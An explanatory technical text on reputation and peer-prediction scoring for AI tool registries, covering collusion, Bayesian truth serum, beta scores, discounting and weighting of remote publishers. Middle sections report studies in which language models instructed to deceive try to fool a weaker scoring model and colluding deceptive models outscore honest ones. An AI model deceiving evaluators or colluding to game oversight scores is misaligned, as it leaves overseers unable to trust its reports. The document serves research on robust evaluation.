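If all the raters agree to say "good", their reports match and each earns −0.39 without having to test the tool. That is 0.24 more than they would earn by reporting honestly. No rater gains by breaking the agreement, because a lone "bad" would earn −1.14. The registry therefore pays more for reports that contain no information about the tool. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of peer prediction, in which uninformative equilibria can pay at least as much as honest ones.

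Miller and colleagues offer a partial remedy for groups of three or more. The registry reduces each rater's score by that of another rater whom the first cannot influence, so the payments add up to zero. Colluders as a group then take no money from the registry, though each still saves the $2 that testing would cost. The paper leaves open whether a smaller group could profit at the honest raters' expense. Miller and colleagues also suggest picking reference raters at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder to coordinate but does not help much if one competitor controls nearly all the names.

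Peer prediction also fails if one rater's experience doesn't help predict another's. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an AI-assisted attempt to design a scheme for eliciting honest grades. An internal reviewer rejected the scheme because its score was independent of the grader's own information and so could not reward honesty. A similar problem arises if East's users tried version 2 of the tool while North's tried version 1. If the registry scores East's reports against North's, 90% of which are good, an honest "bad" would earn about −1.06 on average and a false "good" about −0.46. The scoring also requires individual reports, so a home registry that receives only totals from a remote publisher cannot apply it to the publisher's raters.

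### The Bayesian truth serum and multi-task methods

The original method requires the registry to know how common good tools are and how accurate raters are. The Bayesian truth serum avoids this by asking each rater for a report and a prediction of what others will report. It rewards answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted. In the example above, if the tool is good, about 80% of raters say so, but on average they predict that only 61% will. "Good" is then surprisingly common and earns a bonus. A rater with a bad impression expects "bad" to be the surprisingly common answer, so they have reason to report it.

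The truth serum still assumes that raters start from shared beliefs and, as Prost notes, that they don't collude. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the serum's score as a training reward to reduce language models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The unknown quantity in that paper's model is how answers are distributed among respondents, so a mistake they all share could still earn a reward.

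Multi-task methods compare raters over several subjects, which deals with the agreement to say "good" every time. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use one that needs at least four tasks, split into two batches. For each pair of raters and each batch, let a be the number of tasks that both call good and d the number that both call bad, while b and c count the two kinds of disagreement. The payment multiplies the values of

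ad − bc

for the two batches. If each batch has four tools and the raters agree that two are good and two are bad, each batch gives 4 and the payment is 16. A rater who always says "good" makes c and d zero, so the payment is zero. Under mild assumptions, honesty gives the highest expected payment whatever strategy the others use.

Raters can still collude by agreeing on an irrelevant rule, such as calling a tool good if its name begins with a letter from A to M. If two tools in each batch qualify, the colluders score the full 16. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time average about 1.2, because their impressions often differ. The guarantee of honesty doesn't cover this collusion because it assumes that each report depends only on the rater's own impression. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) warn that their own method can similarly fail when agents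 add shared but unhelpful content to their reports.

### Tests with language model raters

Chen and colleagues had one language model answer questions while several others, built on different base models, judged whether each answer was correct. The judges adjusted their behaviour over repeated rounds to earn more under the determinant payment above, and their majority vote guided the answering model. On three question-answering benchmarks, accuracy was more than 10% higher than with existing methods, and models with 7 billion parameters matched or beat some with 65 billion. However, the method keeps each judge close to a reference policy, such as truthful reporting, so the gains are weak evidence of how it would work with raters who begin with a reason to lie.

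Robertson and Koyejo tested resistance to manipulation more directly. They asked a model whether two responses came from the same source, such as the same document, rather than which response was better. They then changed the responses to try to fool the evaluator. They measured the probability that a faithful pair scores above a problematic one, where 0.5 is chance. Their method scored 0.70 to 0.77 under attack, while models judging quality scored 0.54 to 0.67.

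*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) replaces the second rater with repeated runs of the same model on the same task. This could help a registry with only one rater, but the runs would still agree if the model made the same mistake every time.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, using 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas. Several models answered each question, and another model, often much smaller, acted as a predictor. An answer scored well if seeing it helped the predictor guess what the other models had written. Some of the answering models were instructed to deceive. A model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues attribute this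 to the predictor's weakness. It cannot solve the question itself, so it depends heavily on the answer it sees, and a misleading answer does more damage to its guess.

They also used the scores for training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then retrained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor used for scoring had only 135 million parameters.

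The scores were much less reliable outside technical subjects. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a concern for reputation systems, which often have to rate qualities such as a summary's usefulness. Even when the same model gave both an honest and a deceptive answer, the honest one scored higher on only 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved.

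Collusion remained a problem too. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a smaller, 360-million-parameter predictor, honest models usually still scored higher, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. An attacker can reach such a share with Sybil identities where new names are easy to obtain.

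## Turning reports into a score

A registry can add reports together only if they measure the same quality, on the same scale, for the same kind of task. Suppose Publisher North counts a use as good when the tool returns an answer without an error, while the home registry counts it as good only when someone has checked that the answer is right. A tool that returns wrong answers would do well at North and badly at the home registry. Adding North's 90 good uses to the home registry's 8 would give a total that measures neither reliability nor accuracy, even if everyone had reported honestly.

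Putting ratings on the same scale is easier than making them mean the same thing. A registry can convert stars to numbers between 0 and 1, so that one star becomes 0, four stars 0.75 and five stars 1. But raters in one community may give five stars out of habit, while those in another reserve them for exceptional work. In the eBay sample from 1999, 99.1% of buyers' ratings were positive, so a seller with 95% positive ratings would have been well below average.

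Pinyol and Sabater-Mir compiled a table of 25 models, 15 of which keep one score per subject regardless of context, including the kind of task. A single score is adequate only when all deals are similar.

### Sum, mean and median

Adding up ratings favors those who have more of them. Under eBay's rule of subtracting negative ratings from positive ones, a seller with 1,000 positive and 300 negative ratings scores 700, while a seller with 100 positive ratings and no negative ones scores 100. The mean removes the effect of volume, but one extreme rating can change it a lot. The median, the middle rating when all are in order, hardly changes. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of ratings from each end and averages the rest. The table shows five ratings, each out of 100, and the same five with the highest replaced by a zero.

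| Ratings | Sum | Mean | Median | Mean without highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 | 420 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 0, 80, 82, 84, 86 | 332 | 66.4 | 82 | 82 |

The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest share of false reports that can push the score to any value the attacker wants. For the mean, one false report is enough if the quantity has no upper limit. A single claim that a tool took a million seconds to respond ruins its average response time. On a scale from 0 to 100, one false report in five can shift the mean by at most 20 points, which may still put a good tool below a registry's threshold.

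The median has a breakdown point of about one half. If two of the five ratings are false zeros and the honest ones are 80, 82 and 84, the median is 80, which is still an honest rating. With three false ratings, the attacker can set the median to any value. The trimmed mean in the table withstands one false rating but not two, because the second remains after trimming. The breakdown point is a share of reports, not people, so a high one gives little protection where one party can easily file half of the reports.

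The median also hides problems that affect a minority of users. If a tool deletes the files of 40% of its users and the rest rate it excellent, its median rating is excellent. When reports are only "good" or "bad", the median is a majority vote, so a tool that works 55% of the time gets the same result as one that works 99% of the time. For such reports, a registry needs to estimate how often the tool works.

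### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, assume that a subject has some unknown probability p of performing well next time, and use the reports to estimate it. Before any reports arrive, they treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of seeing r good and s bad reports is proportional to

p^r (1 − p)^s,

so values of p that make the actual reports likely become more plausible and the others less so. The result is a curve known as a beta distribution, and its average is the score:

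(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

The home registry's 8 good and 2 bad uses give 9/12, or 0.75. A tool with no reports scores 0.5, and a tool with one good report scores 0.67, where a plain average would give it 1. This is the same as adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to every record. The formula is much older than reputation systems. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) identifies it as Laplace's rule of succession and uses it to update confidence in a system's safety while the system is running.

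With 800 good and 200 bad uses, the score is 801/1,002, or 0.80. That is only slightly higher than 0.75, but the evidence is far stronger. If the reports are honest and independent, there is a 95% chance that the tool's true success rate lies between 0.48 and 0.94 after ten uses, and between 0.77 and 0.82 after a thousand.

To combine records, a registry adds up the good and bad reports separately and applies the formula to the totals. The home registry and North together have 98 good uses and 12 bad ones, which gives 99/112, or 0.88. The registry can add the reports in any order, but it must not count any report twice.

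Jøsang and Ismail also allow for partial satisfaction, so a half-satisfied rater can add 0.5 to both the positive and negative totals. A registry can give larger transactions more weight so that a seller can't build a record from many trivial sales, but this does not stop a maker from buying its own product.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The score of 0.75 does not show that only ten uses lie behind it. Subjective logic, which Jøsang sets out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, records this separately. It describes what someone thinks of a subject as an *opinion* with three parts that add up to 1. These are belief b that the subject will perform well, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. Each is a share of n, the number of real reports plus the two imaginary ones, so n = r + s + 2. Good reports count as belief, bad reports as disbelief, and the two imaginary ones as uncertainty:

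b = r/n, d = s/n and u = 2/n.

Uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as reports arrive. Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives the beta score again. The table shows this calculation for the running example and three other records.

| Record | Good | Bad | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home registry | 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| North | 90 | 10 | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.892 |
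| South | 40 | 0 | 0.952 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.976 |
| East | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| A thousand uses | 800 | 200 | 0.798 | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.799 |
| Evenly divided | 50 | 50 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

A relying party needs to know a score's uncertainty to judge its risk. Suppose the home registry lists only tools that work at least 70% of the time. Its own record gives a tool a score of 0.75 after ten uses, but there is a 31% chance that the tool's true success rate is below 70%. After 800 good and 200 bad uses, that chance is practically zero. The uncertainty also shows whether more testing is worthwhile. Ten more trials could easily change the listing decision for a tool with ten recorded uses, but they would barely change a score based on a thousand.

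Uncertainty also matters when combining records. If the home registry and North exchanged only their scores, 0.75 and 0.892, they would probably average them and get 0.82. Pooling the underlying reports gives 0.88, because North has ten times as many. A publisher can avoid this problem by sending the full opinion, from which the recipient can recover the number of good reports as 2b/u and bad reports as 2d/u. The recipient can also discount the opinion if it doubts the publisher.

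People seem to treat known and unknown odds differently. Jøsang cites an experiment by Ellsberg with an urn of 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. In subjective logic, red and black both have an expected probability of one third, but only black's probability is uncertain.

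Jøsang therefore ranks the less uncertain of two subjects higher when their scores are equal. This rule gives uncertainty too little weight for choosing tools. A tool with one good report scores 0.667 and would rank above one with 650 good and 350 bad reports, which scores 0.650. A cautious registry could instead require both a minimum score and a maximum uncertainty.

Uncertainty can be low even when the evidence conflicts or is false. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) distinguishes *vacuity*, a lack of evidence, from *dissonance*, conflict within the evidence. The u in the formula measures only vacuity. It is just 0.020 for the evenly divided record, despite the conflict among its raters. It is also low for East, even if one competitor wrote all 30 reports. Pooling all four sources in the running example gives a score of 0.76 with an uncertainty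 of only 0.011. These figures do not show the conflict between East and the other sources or the possibility of fraud.

The score of 0.5 for an unknown subject is an assumption that the designer can change. If a is the *base rate*, meaning the score before any reports, the formula becomes

(r + 2a)/(r + s + 2).

With a base rate of 0.9, the home registry's score rises from 0.75 to 0.82, while the score after a thousand uses stays at 0.80. In *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, Jøsang and Haller (2007) suggest that a community could track its members' average score and start newcomers at that average, or somewhat above or below it.

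### Forgetting old reports

The formulas so far give a report from three years ago the same weight as one from this morning. Jøsang and Ismail add a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. Each time a report arrives, the registry multiplies the old totals of good and bad reports by λ and then adds the new one. At λ = 1 all reports count equally, and at λ = 0 only the latest report counts.

Suppose a tool receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score falls to 0.5 only after the last bad report. With a forgetting factor λ of 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after the seventh.

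Responding this quickly limits how certain the score can become. However many reports arrive, the sum of the two totals never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The uncertainty therefore never falls below 0.167, the same as for the home registry's ten uses, and a tool with only good reports can't score above 0.92. If the tool's behaviour is stable, the registry is discounting old reports that are still good evidence.

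A forgetting factor assumes that behaviour changes over time and that recent reports predict future behaviour better than old ones. Using one λ for everyone also assumes that all subjects change at about the same rate. This is a reasonable approximation for gradual drift, but when a registry shows that an operator has replaced the model behind an agent, starting a new record is more accurate than gradually discounting the old one.

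Jøsang and Ismail's version also measures a report's age by the number of later reports, not by elapsed time. At λ = 0.9, the score's memory is about a quarter of an hour for a tool that gets 1,000 reports a day, and most of a year for one that gets a report each month. Jøsang and Haller instead multiply the totals by λ once per time period. When reports stop, both totals shrink towards zero and the score returns to the base rate. If the home registry's totals shrink to a tenth of their size, 0.8 and 0.2, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The same shrinkage raises East's score from 0.031 to 0.20, so a bad tool can improve its score by staying inactive.

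*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) avoids this by shrinking the imaginary starting reports along with the real ones. An idle subject then keeps its score and loses only the evidence behind it. East's score stays at 0.031 while it is idle, but once the evidence has shrunk to a tenth, three good reports raise the score to 0.50, compared with 0.11 without decay. Under either rule, an attacker who knows the rate of forgetting can time its bad behaviour accordingly.

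### One score or several

Services with the same score can differ in ways that matter to the person using the score. Jøsang and Haller compare a service that gets ten average ratings on a five-level scale with one that gets five of the lowest and five of the highest. Both score 0.5. To show the difference, they extend the beta formula to several levels using a Dirichlet distribution. The registry counts the reports at each level and publishes an estimated probability for each. The first service has an 87% chance of another average rating, while the second has a 45% chance each of the lowest and the highest.

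Divided ratings often mean that people are using an agent for different tasks. Suppose an agent does well on 90 of 100 translations and 2 of 10 bookkeeping jobs. Its combined score is 0.83, but its separate scores are 0.89 for translation and 0.25 for bookkeeping. The combined score would badly mislead a company looking for a bookkeeper.

Separate scores leave less evidence behind each score. If a registry divides 100 reports evenly among 20 kinds of task, each kind has five reports and an uncertainty of 0.29. The registry could use the agent's overall score as the base rate for each task, so that it counts for more when a task has few reports, but it should do this only for related tasks. A separate score is most clearly worthwhile when the tasks require different skills, when failures in one of them are much more serious, or when the reports already show a gap in performance between them.

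A single ranking requires combining the separate scores. An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Prost's system for scientific publishing keeps ten sub-indicators and ranks by the minimum, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 count as 0.3 instead of 0.7. In simulations, this lowered the rank of colluding accounts and floods of generated papers, except when the manipulation was slight, but it also made the ranking of honest accounts match their quality less closely.

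### Beta scores in Deliberative Curation

Johnson's protocol, a current design, uses these methods to govern a shared knowledge base in which AI agents propose entries and vote on whether to accept them. Every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. It gains a success when the community accepts its entry or its vote matches the final decision, and a failure when the community rejects its entry, its vote differs from the final decision, or it receives a sanction. The resulting beta score, combined with a measure of how much other agents trust the agent, determines the weight of its vote. New agents have the minimum weight until they have taken part often enough.

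Johnson tested a simplified version in a simulation with 100 agents, which followed fixed behaviour patterns and did not use language models. Some voted honestly, while others approved everything, copied the voter with the highest reputation, or built up trust in order to abuse it. The agents judged 1,000 entries of known quality in each of 30 runs. The table shows the share of accepted entries that were good.

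| Method | 40% of agents honest | 25% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| Full protocol without reputation weights | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Full protocol with votes visible during voting | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| Simple majority vote | 79.1% | 74.0% |

Reputation weights helped more when fewer agents were honest, but hiding votes until everyone had voted helped even more. When votes were visible, agents could copy whoever had the best reputation, so one respected agent's mistake could spread.

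Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, the programme on X in which users add context to posts. The protocol matched the programme's own decisions on 98.9% of notes, and a simple majority matched them on 99.1%. On the 198 notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol did better, with 99.5% against 98.0%, a difference of three notes. On the 222 notes with the most ratings, it did worse, with 95.0% against 98.2%. Weighting raters by reputation may therefore be most useful when there are few reports, though three notes are weak evidence for this.

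These tests compare reputation weights with no weights, but they do not compare the beta formula with a median or any other scoring method. Johnson also leaves open how fast old evidence should decay. The scores, like Fortytwo's, reward agreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong. Johnson acknowledges that the argument that honest agents earn higher scores is circular, because it assumes they already hold most of the voting weight.

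The protocol also does not meet the requirement that reports measure the same quality. Accepted entries and matching votes count towards the same score, so an agent that writes well gains weight as a reviewer even if it reviews badly. The score does not distinguish between subjects either, so an agent with a good record in chemistry has just as much influence over entries on law. Johnson lists separate reputations for different domains as future work.

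## Weighting reports from remote publishers

A registry may doubt a publisher's reports for several reasons, and each calls for a different correction. Random mistakes weaken the evidence, so the reports should count for less. A publisher that always gives one star too many provides good evidence once the registry subtracts the extra star. Reports made to a different standard need to be converted, and invented reports should have as little influence as possible. Even an honest and careful publisher's reports can mislead if a tool's maker treats that publisher better than other customers, for instance by giving it faster servers.

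The wrong correction can leave a tool's success rate overstated. In the earlier case, North counts every error-free answer as good. Suppose the home registry knows from other tools that only 80% of such answers are right. By the home registry's standard, North's 90 good and 10 bad uses become about 72 good and 28 bad, a success rate of 72%. If the registry instead treated North as 80% trustworthy and scaled down all its reports by a fifth, it would have 72 good and 8 bad, and the success rate would still be 90%.

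### Discounting

The simplest discount multiplies a publisher's counts by a weight between 0 and 1. In the running example, pooling all reports equally gives a score of 0.76. The home registry could instead keep its own ten uses at full weight and apply weights of 0.8 to North's reports, 0.5 to South's and 0.1 to East's. The weighted totals are then 100 good and 13 bad uses, and the beta formula gives 0.88. The score rises mainly because East's 30 bad reports now count as three.

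Jøsang's subjective logic discounts a publisher's opinion instead of its counts. If b, d and u are the publisher's belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the tool, and w is the registry's belief that the publisher is a reliable source, the discounted opinion is

b′ = wb, d′ = wd and u′ = 1 − w + wu.

When the registry discounts a publisher's report, it counts the discounted part as uncertainty about the tool. Low trust in a publisher that praises a tool is therefore not evidence that the tool is bad.

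This rule discounts reports much more heavily than it appears to. At a weight of 0.8, North's opinion of 0.882, 0.098 and 0.020 becomes 0.706, 0.078 and 0.216. That is equivalent to about 6.5 good reports and 0.7 bad ones, so North's 100 reports count as about seven. However many reports North sends, they cannot count as more than 2w/(1 − w), which is eight at this weight.

The two rules suit different kinds of uncertainty. If a fifth of North's reports are accidental duplicates, the other 80 are still valid, and multiplying the counts by 0.8 is correct. But if there is a one-in-five chance that North is worthless as a source, that chance applies to all its reports at once, and more reports from North don't reduce it. If a registry records "0.8" without specifying which kind of uncertainty it represents, its estimate of the strength of its evidence can be off by a factor of ten.

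### Caps on each publisher

A registry can also limit how many reports each publisher can contribute. The table compares the methods, and its last column shows the score if East sends a million bad reports instead of 30.

| Method | Good | Bad | Score | Score after East's flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports equal | 138 | 42 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Weighted counts | 100 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Weighted, then capped at 20 | 46 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
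| Capped at 20, then weighted | 32.4 | 5.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Subjective logic discounting | 16.4 | 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A standard worry is that a provider will flood the system with false reports. Teacy, Luck and colleagues point out in *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* that a provider could add a million invented successes to 100 honest reports and push its own score above 0.9999. Giving the invented reports a low weight is not enough on its own, because a million reports weighted at 0.1 still count as 100,000.

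If each publisher is capped at 20 effective reports after weighting, North contributes 18 good and 2 bad, South 20 good and East 3 bad, for a score of 0.85. The cap prevents any one publisher from overwhelming the rest, but East can still reach it by sending 200 reports, which gives East as much influence as North despite its low weight. The score then falls to 0.65, low enough for the registry to delist the tool if it requires 0.7. Applying the cap before the weight prevents this, because East can then contribute at most two effective reports.

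A cap limits how much evidence large, honest publishers can contribute. North's 80 weighted reports shrink to 20, and the uncertainty of the combined score rises from 0.017 to 0.036. This hardly matters for a tool's ordinary success rate, but it can hide rare failures. If North had recorded 10,000 uses and the tool had deleted files in ten of them, the capped record would contain the equivalent of 0.02 deletions. A cap also gives publishers an incentive to split into several, since each part gets its own allowance.

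### Learning a weight from past reports

So far we have used weights without explaining how to calculate them. In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) calculate them by comparing a source's past reports with what happened afterwards. An agent using TRAVOS asks other agents for reports only when its own experience leaves it too uncertain.

The method sorts scores into five bands, each 0.2 wide. North's current score for the tool is 0.89, which is in the top band (0.8 to 1). The home registry looks up every earlier occasion when North scored a tool in that band and the registry then used the tool itself. It counts the good and bad outcomes and calculates the probability that the underlying success rate is also in the top band. The registry uses that probability as the weight for North's report.

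With no history, the weight is 0.2 because the band covers a fifth of the scale. It rises to 0.68 if nine of ten such uses went well, and to more than 0.99 if 90 of 100 did. The band width sets how much error the registry tolerates, so a wider band makes more publishers look accurate.

TRAVOS then moves the average and spread of the publisher's estimate towards those of someone with no reports. Adjusting the spread makes very large counts shrink the most. At a weight of 0.68, North's 90 good and 10 bad uses count as 8.9 good and 2.0 bad. At the starting weight of 0.2, the 100 uses count as little more than one, and at 0.995 they count as about 93.

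Teacy and colleagues simulated 101 providers with success rates from 0 to 1 and 20 sources reporting on them. Some sources lied by inverting the success rate, reporting 90% as 10%, and others added random noise. They compared their method with a version of the beta reputation system that discards reports far from the average, on the assumption that most sources are honest. The agents in this comparison had no direct experience of the providers.

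When half the sources lied, both methods did better than guessing 0.5 for everyone. TRAVOS improved as it gained experience of the sources, but the other method did not, because it doesn't learn from past reports. When all the sources lied, both did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS was less affected. The other method was slightly better when every source was merely noisy and agents had fewer than ten past dealings with each, probably because the noise averaged out.

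A further test gave agents some direct experience of the providers. When half the sources lied and agents had ten dealings to judge each source by, using the sources' reports temporarily made estimates worse than using direct experience alone. This did not happen with 20 dealings. A registry that has checked a publisher only a few times may therefore do better by ignoring that publisher's reports, even if it uses a method designed to detect liars.

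PeerTrust, which Xiong and Liu published in 2004 for peer-to-peer networks, offers two other ways to set credibility weights. The first uses the rater's own reputation as a trading partner, which assumes that peers who provide good service also give honest ratings. The second compares the ratings that two peers have given to the same subjects. If x and y are their ratings of a shared subject, the similarity is

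1 − √(average of (x − y)²).

If North's ratings differ from the home registry's by 0.1 on every tool they share, its similarity is 0.9. If East's differ by 0.7, its similarity is 0.3. PeerTrust divides each similarity by the total to get weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the ratings. Xiong and Liu simulated peers who cheated and filed false ratings, both separately and in collusion. The first measure failed once most peers were dishonest, since they could vouch for one another, but the similarity measure still worked because it starts from the relying party's own experience.

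### Combining reports with other evidence

A registry may have other evidence besides remote reports. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a model that combines direct experience, witness reports, role-based rules and certified references. The role-based rules assign trust based on relationships between agents, such as having the same owner. Certified references are signed ratings that an agent collects from past customers and shows to new ones.

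Ratings run from −1 to 1 and fade with age. In the standard settings, a rating loses half its weight after five rounds of trading. For each kind of evidence, FIRE calculates a weighted average and a reliability,

(1 − e^(−γS)) × (1 − D/2),

where S is the sum of the ratings' weights and D is their average distance from the mean. The constant γ is set so that one fresh rating makes the first factor 0.5, two make it 0.75 and ten bring it almost to 1. The second factor lowers the reliability when ratings disagree. FIRE then averages the four results, weighting each by its reliability times a fixed importance. The importance is 2 for direct experience and for rules, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references, because a subject will show only its best ones.

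Suppose that in the running example all reports are recent, a good use counts as 1 and a bad one as −1, and there are no rules or references. FIRE then gives the tool a score of 0.58, or 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The home registry's ten uses carry 68% of the weight, and the 170 remote reports together carry the other 32%. Because reliability cannot exceed 1, FIRE in effect caps the combined weight of the witnesses, but not the weight of each publisher among them.

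Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, about half of them unprofitable, where each deal brought a consumer between −10 and 10 points. Consumers who used direct experience and witnesses gained an average of 2.57 points in their tenth deal. Adding certified references raised this to 5.89, because newcomers could get references immediately instead of searching for witnesses. These results show that several kinds of evidence are useful, but all the witnesses and referees were honest. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir accordingly class FIRE among the models that do not account for cheating. *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, a separate paper by Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, adds a check that detects inaccurate reports and lowers the witness's credibility.

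### Reinterpreting a biased publisher

TRAVOS and PeerTrust penalise any difference between a publisher's ratings and the registry's own. They give less weight to a publisher that always awards three stars where the registry would award five, even though its ratings predict the registry's perfectly. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, a model that instead learns what each publisher's ratings mean.

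In an example from the BLADE paper, a buyer knows from ten purchases that one seller nearly always delivers on time. An adviser reports being unsatisfied with this seller nine times out of ten, but satisfied nine times out of ten with a seller the buyer has never used. BLADE infers that the second seller usually delivers late. The adviser may be lying or may care about something else, such as packaging, but the buyer doesn't need to know which. If an adviser's ratings are unrelated to what the buyer experiences, they have effectively no influence on BLADE's estimates.

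Regan and colleagues simulated 20 advisers, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 it did not. Deceptive advisers reported the opposite of every outcome. As their share rose from zero to 100%, the errors of TRAVOS and the majority filter grew, while BLADE's stayed the same. With noisy advisers, BLADE did about as well as the others. Its steady error with deceptive advisers depends on their lying consistently, since reports that are always reversed carry as much information as true ones.

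A more realistic liar would be honest about every tool except one. Regan and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that one colluder has little effect because a buyer will consult many advisers. That is less reassuring for a registry with three publishers. In the running example, South alone supplies 20 of the 113 weighted reports.

HABIT, the model in the 2012 paper by Teacy, Luck and colleagues, takes the same approach but compares each tool's overall record at the publisher with its overall record at the registry. BLADE compares individual outcomes, although a registry and a publisher never observe the same use of a tool. If a tool fails half the time at both, HABIT counts that as agreement, whereas BLADE can learn almost nothing from it. HABIT also allows the registry and publisher to use different scales, and it can estimate an unknown tool's quality from similar tools.

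In simulations, HABIT's average error was as little as half of BLADE's. When half of a source's reports were random, BLADE did no better than ignoring the source, but HABIT still extracted useful information. When all the reports were random, a version of HABIT with no initial assumption about the source fitted patterns to the noise and did worse than ignoring the source until it had data on more providers. A version that initially treated the source as uninformative avoided this mistake but learned more slowly from good sources. HABIT also made accurate predictions when tested on the response times of real news websites.

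These methods need a lot of shared history. In the simulations, the agent could compare its own experience with the source's on up to 250 providers. A home registry that has tested only three of the same tools as East cannot determine whether East's low ratings reflect a strict standard or a grudge. Discounting East's reports is safer until the home registry has tested more of the tools East has rated.

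### Counting the same report twice

All these calculations treat publishers as independent. TRAVOS adds up their reports on that assumption, and HABIT estimates each source's reliability separately. In a federation, however, two publishers may pass on the same upstream reports.

Suppose the home registry has used another tool ten times, with eight bad results, and gives it a score of 0.25. The tool's maker then files 40 false good reports with one catalogue. With a cap of 20 reports per publisher, these raise the score to 0.72. If four other catalogues import the same reports and each counts as a separate publisher, the score rises to 0.92. The cap doesn't prevent this because it limits reports by publisher instead of by origin, and all five publishers' reports come from the tool's maker.

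Provenance records let a registry detect repeated reports. Each report should identify who first filed it, which use and version of the tool it describes, and which publishers have passed it on. The registry can then remove duplicates and apply its cap to the original source. If customers' identities are confidential, publishers can replace each receipt with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that a registry can match copies without seeing the receipt. A publisher that sends only totals can at least give separate totals for first-hand and imported reports.

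A rater's signature stops a publisher from altering a report or presenting it as someone else's, but not from leaving out reports it dislikes or inventing new raters. If two publishers may overlap by an unknown amount, a registry can average their records instead of adding them. North and South would then together contribute 65 good and 5 bad uses instead of 130 and 10. Averaging wastes evidence if the publishers are independent.

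Publishers can also make the same errors without copying each other. If North's and South's raters are all agents built on the same language model, they may accept the same wrong answers from a tool. Provenance records show that the raters share a model only if they include the model that made each judgement.

### When the truth is rarely seen

A registry can learn how much weight to give a publisher's reports only from tools whose quality it later discovers. If the registry follows the publisher's advice, those tools are a skewed sample. When the publisher praises a bad tool, the registry lists it and users soon complain. But if the publisher condemns a good tool, the registry rejects it, so nobody there uses it and the false warning goes undetected. East could keep its influence for years by condemning only its competitors' tools.

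The remedy is to test a random sample of tools, whatever the publishers say about them, including tools the registry has rejected. This takes many trials. A registry that wants 20 outcomes for each of three publishers in each of TRAVOS's five bands needs up to 300 trials, though one trial can provide an outcome for every publisher that has rated the tool. Random selection also prevents a publisher from knowing which of its reports the registry will check.

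*A Framework for Trust Modeling in Multiagent Electronic Marketplaces with Buying Advisors* (Zhang and Cohen, 2013) combines personal and public knowledge to judge advisers and adjusts the balance over time. Similarly, a new registry could start by comparing each publisher's reports with the others' and rely more on its own tests as they accumulate. The early weights would then favour the majority, which is unsafe for a newly released tool. If nobody has used the tool yet, every report about it is false, and the weights would favour lying publishers whose reports agree. *Using hierarchical bayesian models to learn about reputation* (Hendrix, Gal and Pfeffer, 2009) covers the related case in which agents must pay for reports that may be unreliable. Its method simultaneously estimates how reliable the information providers are and how competent the agents they describe are.

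Operators may also set the weights by hand. In *Federated Reputation*, a discussion on the support site for Discourse forum software, one participant suggests giving whole forums a trust level. Members of a forum at level 3 would start at level 2 elsewhere, and would lose that standing if they did not take part. The participant warns that attackers would join the least policed of the trusted forums to reach their real target, and wants any such system to be able to suspend an attacker everywhere at once. The proposal gives no evidence of how well such levels work, but the warning applies equally to registries. A publisher's weight has to reflect how carefully it admits raters, as well as how honest its staff are.

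### Earning weight on easy cases

A dishonest publisher can build up a good record on easy cases and then use the resulting weight for one lie. If 90% of tools work well, a publisher that calls every tool good is right 90% of the time without testing any. TRAVOS is vulnerable to this. After a publisher has made ten correct endorsements of popular tools and no failures, its reports in the top band get a weight of 0.91. If it then invents 100 good uses of its own worthless tool, TRAVOS discounts them to about 39 good uses and one bad. A registry with no other evidence would score the tool at 0.95.

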